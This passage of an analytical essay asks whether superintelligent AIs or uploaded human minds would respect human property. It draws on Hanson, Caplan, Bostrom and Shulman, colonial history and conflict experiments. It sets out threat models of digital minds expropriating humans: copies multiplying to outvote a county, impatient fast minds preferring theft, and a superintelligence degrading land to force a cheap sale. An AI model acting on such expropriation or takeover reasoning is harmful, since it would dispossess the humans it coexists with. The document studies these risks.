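The uploaded man also shares interests with his biological aunt. His parents still have biological bodies, and he owned a house and a pension before his upload existed. If the law treats the upload as the same owner, its claim to them depends on the same rule that protects his aunt. A rule that allowed the robbery of biological humans would ruin his parents and cast doubt on everything he acquired while he was biological.

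Uploads would also want many of the protections humans want. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that some digital minds may not care about being switched off or about taking part in politics. Owen presumably cares about both, at least at first.

The economist Bryan Caplan drew the opposite conclusion about human-like minds in a review for Econlib (2016). He expected humans to stay in charge of AIs with robot-like psychology, but thought human-like uploads would probably do terrible things to the first humans who met them. He predicted that within a few of their own generations, uploads would have a separate identity and social network, which he saw as the preconditions for ugly group conflict. Caplan is too confident about robot-like AIs, since an agent can take people's land without hating them. But he is right that an upload inherits tribal loyalty and resentment along with sympathy.

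### Living on investments beside ems

In Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), uploaded human minds, or "ems", take over nearly all work. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that they would crowd into a few dense cities, typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and earn barely enough to subsist. Humans could not earn a living by working, but they would start with most of the capital and live on their investments. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so, and a portfolio that kept pace would be worth about 4,000 times as much after a year. Caplan gives such growth at most a one-in-a-million chance, even if ems arrive. People with no investments would depend on charity whether or not the economy grew that fast.

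In the book, Hanson calls it a "reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of this world. He bases this hope on shared law, as he had before, but also on closely connected financial and political systems and direct social ties between ems and humans. Unlike the AIs in his earlier comparison, ems also age. He thinks minds lose flexibility with experience, so an em has a useful career of perhaps a subjective century before it must retire to a slower speed. At 1,000 times human speed, that century takes about five weeks, so a working em that helped to rob slow retirees would soon be a slow retiree itself.

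Caplan replied to this hope in a later exchange on Econlib. He calculated that if each em generation has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk is about 40 per cent per calendar year. That figure implies roughly a hundred generations a year. If generations last 25 years and ems run at 1,000 times human speed, there would be forty a year, and the risk would be 18 per cent in one year and 98 per cent over twenty. Hanson answered that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last a year or two.

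Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continue at historically typical intervals, but on digital rather than biological timescales, a normal human lifespan would contain more of them than anyone could expect to survive. They conclude that human security requires an ultra-stable peace.

Caplan's calculation assumes that every generation has the same independent risk. Suppose instead that nineteen out of twenty possible em civilisations would never rob humans, while the twentieth has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in each generation. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 per cent, but the total risk never exceeds 5 per cent, however many generations pass. So speed is much less dangerous if em institutions and characters don't change, but copying and self-modification make that hard to count on.

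### Copying, selection and self-modification

Most ems might be nothing like Owen. Hanson expects nearly all of them to be copies of the few hundred humans best suited to em work, and many copies to last only a few hours before they end or retire. The landowner's safety would then depend on the character of those few hundred people rather than on how kind humans are on average.

Selection among copies can change a population even if no individual changes. Suppose that 990 of the first 1,000 uploads respect other people's boundaries even when doing so disadvantages them, and ten don't. If the ten earn enough extra to multiply 10 per cent faster each subjective year, their copies will outnumber the rest after 49 such years, or eighteen calendar days. Selection could also favour honesty, because uploads would rather hire and lend to copies they can trust. Hanson expects all the copies of one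 person to police each other to protect their shared reputation. But this rewards good conduct only towards those whose opinion affects business, and that group may soon exclude humans.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks such groups might be more likely to override human values, though they could also help to solve global coordination problems. They would be harder to deter, because a copy that expects to end tonight and knows that a thousand others will carry on has little to fear from prison. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that legal penalties might have to target the group's goals or whoever created such minds.

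Owen might also edit himself. An employer could ask him to remove the homesickness that distracts him from work, and he might lose his affection for his aunt as well. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people who change their motives without foreseeing the drawbacks may no longer want to change them back. As one safeguard, they propose letting earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of a modification and veto it. A copy of Owen from his first day, stored where the later Owen could not alter it, could protect the landowner better than Owen's promise would.

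Self-modification could also make a promise more reliable than any human's. Owen might make his respect for her title permanent and let an inspector she has reason to trust confirm the change. He would have to do this while he still cared about her, and the inspector would have to understand the change.

Uploads have a strong reason of their own to support property law, because anyone who breaks into the computer running an upload can copy, alter or delete that upload. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation appears comparatively safe if property rights in computing time are essentially enforceable, and is more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. But uploads could protect computers very strictly and still leave rivers unprotected.

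### The dispute over em rights

Humans and uploads may also need different rights. In 2010 the futurist George Dvorsky proposed seven rights for fully conscious emulations, which he repeated in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* Under these rights, nobody could shut an emulation down, experiment on it or manipulate its source code against its will. It would have full access to that code, privacy for its mental states, self-determination, and the right to copy or not copy itself. Dvorsky wanted to add a right suggested by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, to live in real time so that an emulation can take part in non-digital society.

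Hanson objected in *Random Rights Are Bad* that rights limit options, which usually leaves people worse off. If the law required every prepared meal to come with a waiter, a tablecloth and a window seat, food trucks would go out of business. The cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so an upload that could live at a thousandth of human speed for 1 dollar a month would need 1,000 dollars a month to live at human speed. A right to run at human speed might therefore make its existence unaffordable. Hanson accepted that limiting options sometimes helps people strategically, but he wanted anyone proposing a right to explain how it would help.

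He then asked readers to imagine that farmers had guaranteed their descendants the things farmers liked. People today would have rights to dark and quiet nights, a king of their own ethnicity and severe punishment for heretics. He doubted that rights designed to preserve our way of life would suit ems any better.

A reader replied that if ems could waive Dvorsky's rights, they would lose no opportunities, and the rights would still stop people from making ems to abuse them. Hanson added that there are good reasons to prevent anyone from forcing ems into lives they did not choose.

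There is a strategic reason for a right against coerced deletion. If the owner of the computer running an upload may delete the upload at any time, the upload will accept almost any terms to stay alive. The right removes that threat. Coerced copying is dangerous in a different way, because the owner could try a different threat on each of a thousand copies and then use the most effective one on the original. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) accordingly treats the vulnerability of uploads as more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics.

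Copying is also a reason to make some rights impossible to waive. Even if only one upload in a million would agree to be deleted without notice, an employer could hire that one and copy it a million times. Bostrom and Shulman do not consider informed consent a reliable safeguard, because they warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

Some protections that humans might want do less well on Hanson's test. He counts property rights as useful, and these include the landowner's title. But a six-month cooling-off period on land sales would feel like 500 years to a fast em, and ems might see it much as we would see a farmer's right to dark nights.

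### Equal rights for people who can copy themselves

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who injure them. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. A right to copy oneself would have this effect if every copy had an equal vote.

Suppose a county of 100,000 adults votes on whether to seize the upland, and every human votes against it. Owen votes in favour and doubles the number of his copies each day. After 17 days there are 131,072 of him, enough to pass the measure.

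The same thing happens to income. Suppose the county shares a billion dollars a year among its residents, so that each human gets $10,000. Owen then makes copies until he has 900,000, all running at 1,000 times human speed. The humans' share now depends on how the county counts its residents.

| Rule for votes and payments | Humans' share of the votes | Yearly payment to each human | Yearly payment to each copy |
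|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every mind | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| In proportion to speed | 0.01% | $1.11 | $1,111 |
| Equal for every original person | 99.999% | About $10,000 | About 1 cent |

If every mind gets an equal share of money, copying is profitable until a copy's share only just covers its running costs. For example, if 1 billion dollars a year is split equally and a slow copy costs 50 dollars a year to run, the population could grow to 20 million, and each human would also get 50 dollars. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies able to mass-produce minds must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds, and that a universal basic income would require limits on reproduction. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which would leave humans with almost no say.

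Counting original persons protects humans best, but it is hard to defend for long, because a copy that has spent a subjective century apart from Owen has its own friends, debts and opinions. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Bostrom and Shulman also think equal status permits some unequal treatment. For example, the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive to make them.

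*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that this approach adapts the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but does not account for the fact that the concepts behind it will not survive an intelligence explosion. The county's difficulties support that objection for rights that governments grant per person. Property is different because Owen makes nobody else poorer when he divides his savings among his copies. Humans and ems could therefore share property and contract law much more easily than equal votes.

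But voters can change property law. If copies get equal votes, humans' property depends on what the copies decide. Humans could protect themselves by giving copies fewer votes, which would create the separate legal classes that Hanson hoped a shared law would avoid.

A fixed share for humans would at least not shrink as uploads multiplied. Bostrom and Shulman consider giving humans 0.01 per cent of all resources and the rest to digital minds that can benefit far more from those resources. They think ordinary humans might find this at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything, because total wealth would be so large. Honouring the human share would therefore take very little from the digital minds, but someone would still have to enforce it.

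### What speed does to patience

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a subjective year in just under nine hours, so a one-year lawsuit lasts 1,000 subjective years for it. Suppose it discounts the future by 5 per cent per subjective year, as an impatient human might discount an ordinary year. It would then weight a payoff one calendar year away by 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. A promise to hand over the world's yearly output, roughly 100 trillion dollars, in one calendar year would be worth less than a millionth of a cent to it today.

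Thompson's case for patience rests on backups and unlimited lifespan, which make a digital agent likely to be around to collect a later payoff but don't make it willing to wait. Even in the easiest case, the ruler needed a yearly discount factor of 0.78 to prefer taxing people to robbing them. This upload's discount factor is far lower, and collecting the tax more often would not help much, because humans would produce no faster. A tax of 30 a year for ever would be worth about 0.6 to it, compared with 100 from stealing everything at once. A court could not deter it with a fine of any size if the fine were payable only at the end of a year-long case.

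The landowner would be safer for the same reason. Seizing her upland would cost a million dollars upfront and save 60,000 dollars a year in rent. This upload values all the future savings at only about 1,200 dollars, so it would rather sign the lease. An impatient agent has less reason to seize property that is expensive to take and pays back slowly, but more reason to steal cash and anything else it can use immediately.

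The usual arguments for patience still apply to an agent that discounts future payoffs by calendar time, or doesn't discount them at all. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible need not mind waiting for them, but an upload may inherit human impatience while running a thousand times faster than a human, so that a calendar year feels like a thousand years. To value next year's payoff at 95 per cent of today's, it would have to discount by only about 0.005 per cent per subjective year. It might edit itself to be that patient, and Bostrom and Shulman list more patient investment among the possible benefits of mental modification. It could also run at human speed for the year and experience only one year of waiting, though it would have to leave its business to others in the meantime.

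Patience also matters less when rewards and penalties arrive at em speed. Other ems could refuse to trade with a thief within hours, and em judges could finish a trial lasting one subjective year overnight. A fine imposed the next morning would keep 95 per cent of its deterrent effect. The landowner could benefit from such a court, but she would sleep through the trial and have to rely on a lawyer who runs at em speed to present her case.

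Credit markets would reduce the effect of personal impatience, because an upload that can borrow and lend would value future payments at the market interest rate. If safe investments doubled every month, a dollar due in a year would be worth 1/4,096 of a dollar today. That is far more than the 5 × 10⁻²³ implied by impatience alone, but too little to make an annual tax on human work more attractive than theft. Patient uploads would also save more and might come to own most of the wealth. At 1,000 times human speed, this could happen within months if their property were safe from theft.

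## The historical record of treaties and property between unequal peoples

Whether a stronger group gains more by trading with a weaker one or stealing from it depends on what it would give up or lose by each, and a modeller has to assume those amounts. The United States faced this choice with Native American nations for more than a century, and its government recorded the treaties it signed, the prices it paid and the battles it fought.

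At first, both law and circumstance favoured buying Indian land over seizing it. In the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, Congress declared that this land "shall never be taken from them without their consent", and in 1790 it gave the federal government the sole right to buy it. The government had little money and few soldiers, and Native nations could have sided with Britain or Spain. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that settlements by a few intruders on Indian land would cost other Americans a thousand times their value in war taxes.

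### Raid or trade

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why settlers mostly bought land from Native Americans at first and later mostly fought them for it. As in Fearon's account of war, both sides would rather settle than fight. A sale can still fail if they disagree about who would win, if it is unclear who may sell the land, or if the people who decide to fight do not bear the burden of fighting.

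*Raid or Trade?* compares the number of treaties and battles between Native Americans and whites. According to a summary by the journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and after the Civil War battles multiplied while treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper puts the end of the mostly peaceful period earlier, at about 1830.

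Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame on the standing army. Suppose some land is worth 10,000 dollars to a group of settlers, its owners would sell for 4,000, and taking it by force would cost 12,000. Settlers who would have to pay for the fighting themselves will buy the land and gain 6,000. If distant taxpayers fund an army that covers 11,000 of the cost, the settlers gain 9,000 by fighting, although the country as a whole loses 2,000. An army also creates professional soldiers whose careers benefit from war.

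The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Tierney dates the start of the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemic against the federal government, dates its replacement of the militias to 1865. Yet federal regulars had already defeated an alliance of Native nations at Fallen Timbers, in Ohio, in 1794. The army later grew a great deal, but in the same decades the frontier reached the Great Plains, where mounted peoples fought well and moved across boundaries that settlers found hard to identify. A dozen or so decade totals are too few to separate the army's effect from that of conditions on the Plains.

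A case from Canada supports the idea that people fight less when they have to bear the burden themselves. French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, the Acadians, lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. They had few soldiers, and much of their farmland was tidal marsh they had drained themselves. British forces ended the arrangement by deporting most of the Acadians, beginning in 1755.

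A superintelligence that seized the upland would use its own resources to fight, so it would lack the settlers' reason to start a wasteful war. But the settlers' restraint depended on fighting taking a lot of resources, and the superintelligence might need very few.

### Worse terms without a battle

Counting treaties as trade makes the early period look more voluntary than it was. After Andrew Jackson defeated one faction of the Creek nation in 1814, he made the whole nation sign a treaty giving up more than 20 million acres, including land that belonged to Creeks who had fought on his side.

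Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, studied the terms of the treaties rather than their number. He collected about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911, used software to compare their wording, and placed them on a scale from lenient to harsh. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the Native nations weaker. He found little change in 1871, when Congress ended treaty-making, although historians had often treated that year as the turning point. The change in the 1820s came decades before either date given for the standing army, so the shift in power made treaty terms worse before it led to fighting in place of treaties.

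Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the US government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for Indian land. By the twentieth century it had paid some $800 million, according to figures that the Independent Institute takes from Anderson and McChesney. That is about 42 cents an acre over the 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous states, whereas from 1820 the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre.

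Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object to treating raiding and trading as alternatives, since settlers often used violence to get a better trade. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, which can include driving away game or spreading disease. The Native nation then chooses how much to resist. Finally, the settlers make an offer, and the two sides go to war if the nation refuses it.

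A hypothetical example shows how violence can lower the price of land in such a game. Suppose a nation values its hunting ground at 100, has an even chance of holding it in a war, and would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 40 to the nation, so it will not sell for less. Now suppose settlers first drive off enough game to reduce the land's value to the nation to 60, and weaken the nation until its chance of holding the land is one in four. War is then worth only 5 to the nation, so the settlers can buy the land for 5, leaving a treaty and no battle in the historical record. A superintelligence that ruined the landowner's pasture before making an offer could likewise buy her river for less.

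Settlers in the model use more violence when it costs them less or when resistance costs the nation more. Sympathisers who lower the nation's cost of resisting therefore reduce the violence and raise the price.

The legal scholar Eric Kades opens *The dark side of efficiency* (2000) with Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that Americans had dispossessed the Indians "tranquilly, legally, philanthropically". Kades argues that the United States chose whatever methods made expropriation cheapest, including a rule of property law. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court refused to recognise land purchases that private buyers had made directly from Native nations. This left the federal government as the only lawful buyer, so a nation that thought the offer too low had nobody else to sell to.

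### The Cherokee

The Cherokee had more legal protection than most Native nations. In 1791 the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not ceded. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, a newspaper printed in their own script, and farms much like those of their white neighbours, including some that used slave labour. Georgia wanted their land, especially after prospectors found gold there. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president offer land west of the Mississippi in exchange for land in the east but did not authorise him to move anyone by force.

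When the Cherokee went to court, the Supreme Court said in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) that it could not hear their case because they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, it held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia kept applying them, and President Jackson did not stop the state.

In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, acting without their government's authority, signed the Treaty of New Echota. It exchanged all Cherokee land in the east for five million dollars and territory in the west. The Cherokee government protested on behalf of most of the nation, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers and militia rounded up most of the Cherokee who remained and sent them west. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 of roughly 16,000 died.

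Assadi blames Cherokee removal on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks removal hurt Americans too, because it gave other Native nations less reason to trust American offers and so made the later Indian wars worse. He may well be right, but the people who gained from removal were mostly not the ones who suffered from those wars.

Removal also counts against his general argument that expropriating one group makes other owners fear for their own property. Georgia gave Cherokee farms and gold lots to its white citizens by lottery, and the winners evidently expected to keep them. Investors did not flee the state. White owners did not expect to be treated the same way, even though they had lived alongside the Cherokee, signed contracts with them and used the same courts.

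### Promises enforced late

The United States also forced the Creek nation west in the 1830s, promising the Creeks a permanent home on their new land. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court enforced part of that promise. Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom Oklahoma had convicted of sex crimes, argued that the state had no power to try him because the crimes took place on the Creek reservation. The justices agreed, five to four, because Congress had never clearly abolished the reservation, which covers about three million acres and includes much of Tulsa.

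The decision concerned who may prosecute crimes and did not return any land. Congress had divided the Creeks' shared land into individual plots around 1900, and most of it soon passed to outsiders. The majority accepted that Congress may break its treaties if it says so clearly. In Wenar's terms, the Creeks have a claim that courts will enforce but no immunity against Congress.

American Indian magazine's *1871* notes that when Congress stopped making treaties, it agreed to honour the roughly 368 it had already ratified. Within six years it broke one of the best known, an 1868 treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota and required three-quarters of their adult men to consent to any further cession. After prospectors found gold, Congress cut off food supplies until the Lakota gave up the hills. The government collected signatures from about a tenth of the men, and Congress took the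 land by statute in 1877. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that this was a taking and upheld an award of more than 100 million dollars with interest. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land.

Courts have also changed their minds about whether Native nations have property rights in their land. The legal scholar Joseph William Singer quotes an 1835 Supreme Court opinion that called their right of occupancy as sacred as white people's full ownership, and a 1955 opinion that said it was "not a property right". The 1955 case came from Alaska, Assadi's main example of property that a stronger majority leaves alone. The federal government had sold timber from land claimed by a Tlingit clan, and the court held that the government owed the clan nothing. Other Americans left most Alaskans' property alone, but not that of people whom the law did not recognise as owners. Congress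 partly made up for this in 1971, when it granted Alaska Natives 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars.

### Tasmania, India and New Zealand

Tasmania is Assadi's clearest case of a total seizure that benefited the seizers. The British settled the island in 1803 without recognising that its several thousand inhabitants owned any of it. In the war of the 1820s, colonists killed hundreds of Aboriginal people and lost more than 200 of their own. By 1835 the government had moved about 200 Aboriginal survivors to Flinders Island, where most died of disease.

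The British could have bargained with the Tasmanians but had little reason to, since they wanted pasture and could take it. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. However, from 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent an agent, George Augustus Robinson, across the island to talk to the remaining groups, and most of the survivors came in after dealing with him. In 1846 some of those on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been captured but had given up their country under an agreement. Arthur came to think that failing to make a treaty at the start had been a fatal error. The Tasmanians did not die out completely, and thousands of people on the island today trace their descent to them.

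In India the British took much less than they could have. Assadi points out that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In the decade before the 1857 rebellion, the governor-general annexed princely states, sometimes because a ruler had died without a natural heir. Several dispossessed rulers joined the rebellion, while many of the remaining princes helped put it down. Queen Victoria then promised to respect the princes' rights as her own, and the annexations largely stopped. More than 500 states survived, covering about two-fifths of the subcontinent.

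The princes were useful to the British because they kept order cheaply in a country where fewer than 200,000 British people lived among some 300 million Indians. They were also dominated in Pettit's sense. In 1926 the viceroy told the Nizam of Hyderabad, the richest of them, that no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with the Crown as an equal. After the British left, India absorbed the princes' states, using troops against Hyderabad. India's constitution guaranteed the former rulers an annual payment, but parliament abolished it in 1971, when the princes no longer had any power to bargain with.

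Britain was the stronger power overall, but Māori outnumbered settlers in New Zealand by perhaps forty to one in 1840, when more than 500 chiefs signed the country's founding treaty, the Treaty of Waitangi. The English text gave the Crown sovereignty and guaranteed Māori possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. Nearly all the chiefs signed a Māori translation, which gave the Crown something closer to governorship and let the chiefs keep their full chiefly authority. The chiefs did not control the translation, and the Crown later enforced terms different from those they had agreed to.

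By about 1860 the settlers were as numerous as Māori. War followed, and an 1863 statute let the government confiscate the land of tribes it considered rebellious. But most of the land changed hands without confiscation. A new court converted shared tribal land into titles held by named individuals, who could sell them separately and often had to sell to pay for surveys and court hearings. In 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity". Māori owned about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and about a quarter in 1910.

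The treaty later regained some force. In 1975 parliament set up a tribunal to hear claims about breaches, and ten years later it allowed claims dating back to 1840. In 1995 the Waikato tribes received land and money worth 170 million New Zealand dollars for land confiscated in the 1860s, a small fraction of what that land was worth by 1995. As with the Creek reservation, a written promise gave later courts and politicians something to enforce. By then the settlers' descendants regarded the promise as binding on themselves, and enforcing it cost them little.

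### Miners and bandits

Rights sometimes appeared without any government where force was roughly equal. The economist John Umbeck studied the California gold rush, which began in 1848, when the territory had almost no civil authority. Miners in each district wrote contracts that limited the size of a claim, set the amount of work required to keep it, and committed all of them to defend one another's claims. According to the Independent Institute, a miner who broke the rules lost this protection, and anyone could then take his claim.

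Umbeck argued that a miner would agree to a contract only if it gave him a claim worth at least what he could win and hold by force. Nearly all the miners carried guns, which make a small man about as dangerous as a large one, so they had to divide the ground fairly evenly. If he was right, claims would be smaller where the gold was richer, because more men would fight to get in, and this is broadly what he found.

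The contracts did not protect everyone in the gold fields. From 1850 a heavy state tax drove many Mexican and other foreign miners off their claims. California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in the late 1840s to about 30,000 in 1870, through disease, hunger and killings that the state often paid for. Federal agents signed eighteen treaties with Native groups in 1851 and 1852, but the Senate rejected them and kept them secret for half a century. Armed men with secure claims lived within a few miles of people who had none, and robbing those people did not make the armed men's own property less safe.

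Peter Leeson's study of nineteenth-century west central Africa, which Thompson adapted for his model of payment in advance, is more encouraging for the weak. Armed caravans travelled between the coast and villages in the interior that produced ivory, rubber and wax. The villagers could not beat a caravan or chase it, and refusing to trade with one that had robbed them would not stop it from robbing them again. So they kept little in stock, took payment in advance in cloth or other imported goods, and then gathered the goods they owed. A caravan that was owed ivory had a reason to keep its debtors alive and protect them from other raiders.

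Credit protected villagers' goods better than it protected the villagers. West central Africa supplied more captives to the Atlantic slave trade than any other region, and raiders who could sell villagers did not need them to gather goods. Credit helped most where raiders could not profit from capturing the producers.

### What collapsed under War Communism

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins an economy is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. On Filan's podcast he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the combined population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent.

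These figures are mostly sound. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* puts the output of large-scale industry in 1921 at 21 per cent of its 1913 level, which matches Assadi's number. Output from small workshops fell less, so total industrial output was 31 per cent of its 1913 level. The 1920 harvest was about two-fifths smaller than that of 1913, and drought made the 1921 harvest worse. The population figure also fits the usual estimates.

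Nobody can say exactly how much of the damage expropriation did, because Russia went through a world war, a civil war and a blockade in the same years. In 2011 the economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison reconstructed Russia's national income for the period and described the two wars together as the deepest economic trauma of the country's twentieth century.

Expropriation surely did some of the damage, but mainly where it hit people who were producing something. The Bolsheviks requisitioned peasants' surplus grain, so peasants planted less. In 1921 Lenin's government replaced requisitioning with a fixed tax and let peasants sell the rest. Within about five years farm output was close to its pre-war level, even though the landlords never got back the estates they had lost in 1917.

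Japan is a cleaner test. Between 1947 and 1950, under American occupation, the government made landlords sell about a third of the country's farmland, and inflation left the payments almost worthless. The tenants became owners, and the economy then grew very fast for two decades. Taking land from owners who didn't farm it did not frighten the tenants who did, because the tenants received it. A landowner who lives on rent from a superintelligence is in the position of the Japanese landlords rather than the Russian peasants.

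Two facts support Assadi. The Bolsheviks also repudiated the tsar's foreign debts and afterwards found it hard to borrow abroad, so robbing passive investors did hurt them. And they did not keep to their distinction between idle and working owners. Their 1918 constitution declared that he who does not work shall not eat, but they were soon taking grain from peasants who worked, and from 1929 Stalin's government took the peasants' land and animals as well. AIs with savings could reasonably worry about a distinction that broke down within twelve years. The distinction did last in Japan, where the government came to depend on the new owners' votes.

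### How the weaker side has usually fared

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, write that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker side. They conclude that people should not build superintelligent agents without first finding a way to make them safe by design. They give no examples from human history, and their more detailed comparisons are with invasive species and extinctions that humans have caused unintentionally.

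Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took, and notes that even the Mongols and the conquistadors did not seize everything. The city-state of Tlaxcala, for example, which fought beside Cortés against the Aztecs, kept its own government and many privileges for most of the colonial period.

Both claims can be true, because a people can lose nearly everything without suffering total expropriation. In 2021 Justin Farrell and colleagues estimated in *Science* that Native nations in the contiguous United States had lost about 99 per cent of their historical land. Bengio and colleagues better describe the usual result in the cases here. Assadi's claim also offers little reassurance to someone who wants to keep a particular river, since conquerors who left people some property usually took whatever they wanted most.

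Neither side drew its cases at random. Peoples who disappeared early left few treaties for historians to count, which makes the past look gentler than it was. But historians also rarely write about the years in which a strong country left a weak one alone. Liechtenstein, for example, has survived without an army since 1868. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, stronger countries reversed the annexation within months, partly because they wanted borders in general to stay safe. Assadi relies on this mechanism, which worked for Kuwait because the stronger countries saw it as a state like themselves.

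Disease makes the American cases harder to interpret. The smallpox epidemic of 1837 killed perhaps nine in ten of the Mandan people on the upper Missouri. Epidemics weakened nations before they could bargain and made land look empty to settlers, so some of the loss had little to do with broken promises. A superintelligence would not benefit from the same accident, but it might be able to dispossess humans without it.

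Other differences suggest that humans facing a superintelligence would do worse. Weaker peoples have had sympathisers among the stronger. Missionaries campaigned against Cherokee removal, and the Removal Act passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97. British humanitarians helped bring about the Treaty of Waitangi. In the model by Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, such allies lower violence and raise prices, but nothing guarantees that humans would have allies among AIs.

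Weaker peoples could also learn from stronger ones. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, devised a script for his language by 1821, and within a few years much of the nation could read it. Māori bought muskets and built earthworks that withstood British artillery. Lakota and Cheyenne fighters, some with repeating rifles, destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in 1876. In each case, both sides had the same kind of brain but differed in numbers, tools and organisation, and the weaker side could close part of the gap within a generation. Unless they became uploads, humans could not close a gap in intelligence by buying the other side's weapons or learning to read its laws.

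## What experiments and incidents with people and present AI systems show

In economic experiments, the weaker side of a conflict often does better than its resources would suggest. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) explain in *The Paradox of Power* that the initially poorer side has more reason to fight and less reason to produce, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting.

In the theory behind these experiments, two sides each divide their resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into one pot, and the fighting decides how they split it. In the simplest version, each side's share of the pot equals its share of the total fighting effort. Suppose the rich side has 20 units and the poor side has 10. Each then does best to put 7.5 units into fighting, which leaves 15 units between them for production. Each side takes half of the pot, or 7.5 units,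 even though the rich side started with twice as much. Fighting has used up half of the 30 units they had at the start.

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the theory in 24 experiments with 279 people, and the results supported the paradox. In the theory, though, the richer side pulls ahead when conflict is so decisive that a modest lead in fighting effort wins most of the pot. If twice the effort wins two-thirds of the pot, the poorer side can keep up, but if it wins sixteen-seventeenths, the poorer side usually can't.

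The simple version at first seems good for the owner of the upland. Suppose a superintelligence has 99 units and she has one. She spends her whole unit on fighting, and the superintelligence does best to spend nine. That leaves a pot of 90 units. She gets a tenth of it, or nine units, which is nine times what she started with.

But this result assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective whoever uses it. A superintelligence would also fight better. If each of its units counted for 100 of hers, she would end with 0.99 units, slightly less than she began with. If each counted for 10,000, she would end with 0.1. The experiments gave some people more resources than others, but they didn't test such a large gap in ability, because all the participants were human.

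### Property where theft is free

People can sometimes create property without anyone to enforce it. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010), Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson set up a small economy in which people could specialise and trade, but could also take each other's goods without losing anything themselves. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a demonstration in which students bantered and scolded one another in a chat room while taking each other's things. Wilson thought they were laughing in amazement at how precarious respect for property was.

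Some groups nevertheless stopped stealing. Kimbrough and colleagues found that property emerged when people organised themselves into groups, understood what they could gain from trade, convinced the others that everyone would benefit, and showed by their actions that they meant to cooperate. In some versions, people could also pay to protect their own goods, which tended to make the results worse. This fits Buchanan's island, where both men waste effort on guarding.

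A follow-up, Kimbrough's *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (2011), tested whether behavior when property rights are enforced predicts behavior when they are not. It used software agents tuned to behave as people do when outside enforcement protects their goods. The agents' behavior did not predict what people did once anyone could steal. In five of six sessions, people invented "mutual taking", in which two people trade by letting each other take goods. The agents also adopted mutual taking when given the option.

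Other experiments suggest that people can learn to respect property but that early experience matters. *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018) gave people resources at different times. Many started by grabbing from others, who could resist, though resisting left both sides worse off. Over time they began taking turns giving, although the instructions never suggested it. *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson) gave groups different histories before letting three villages trade over long distances. Those whose property rights had gone unenforced later found it harder to specialise and trade with strangers. This lends some support to Assadi's hope that AIs will follow human property law if they develop under it.

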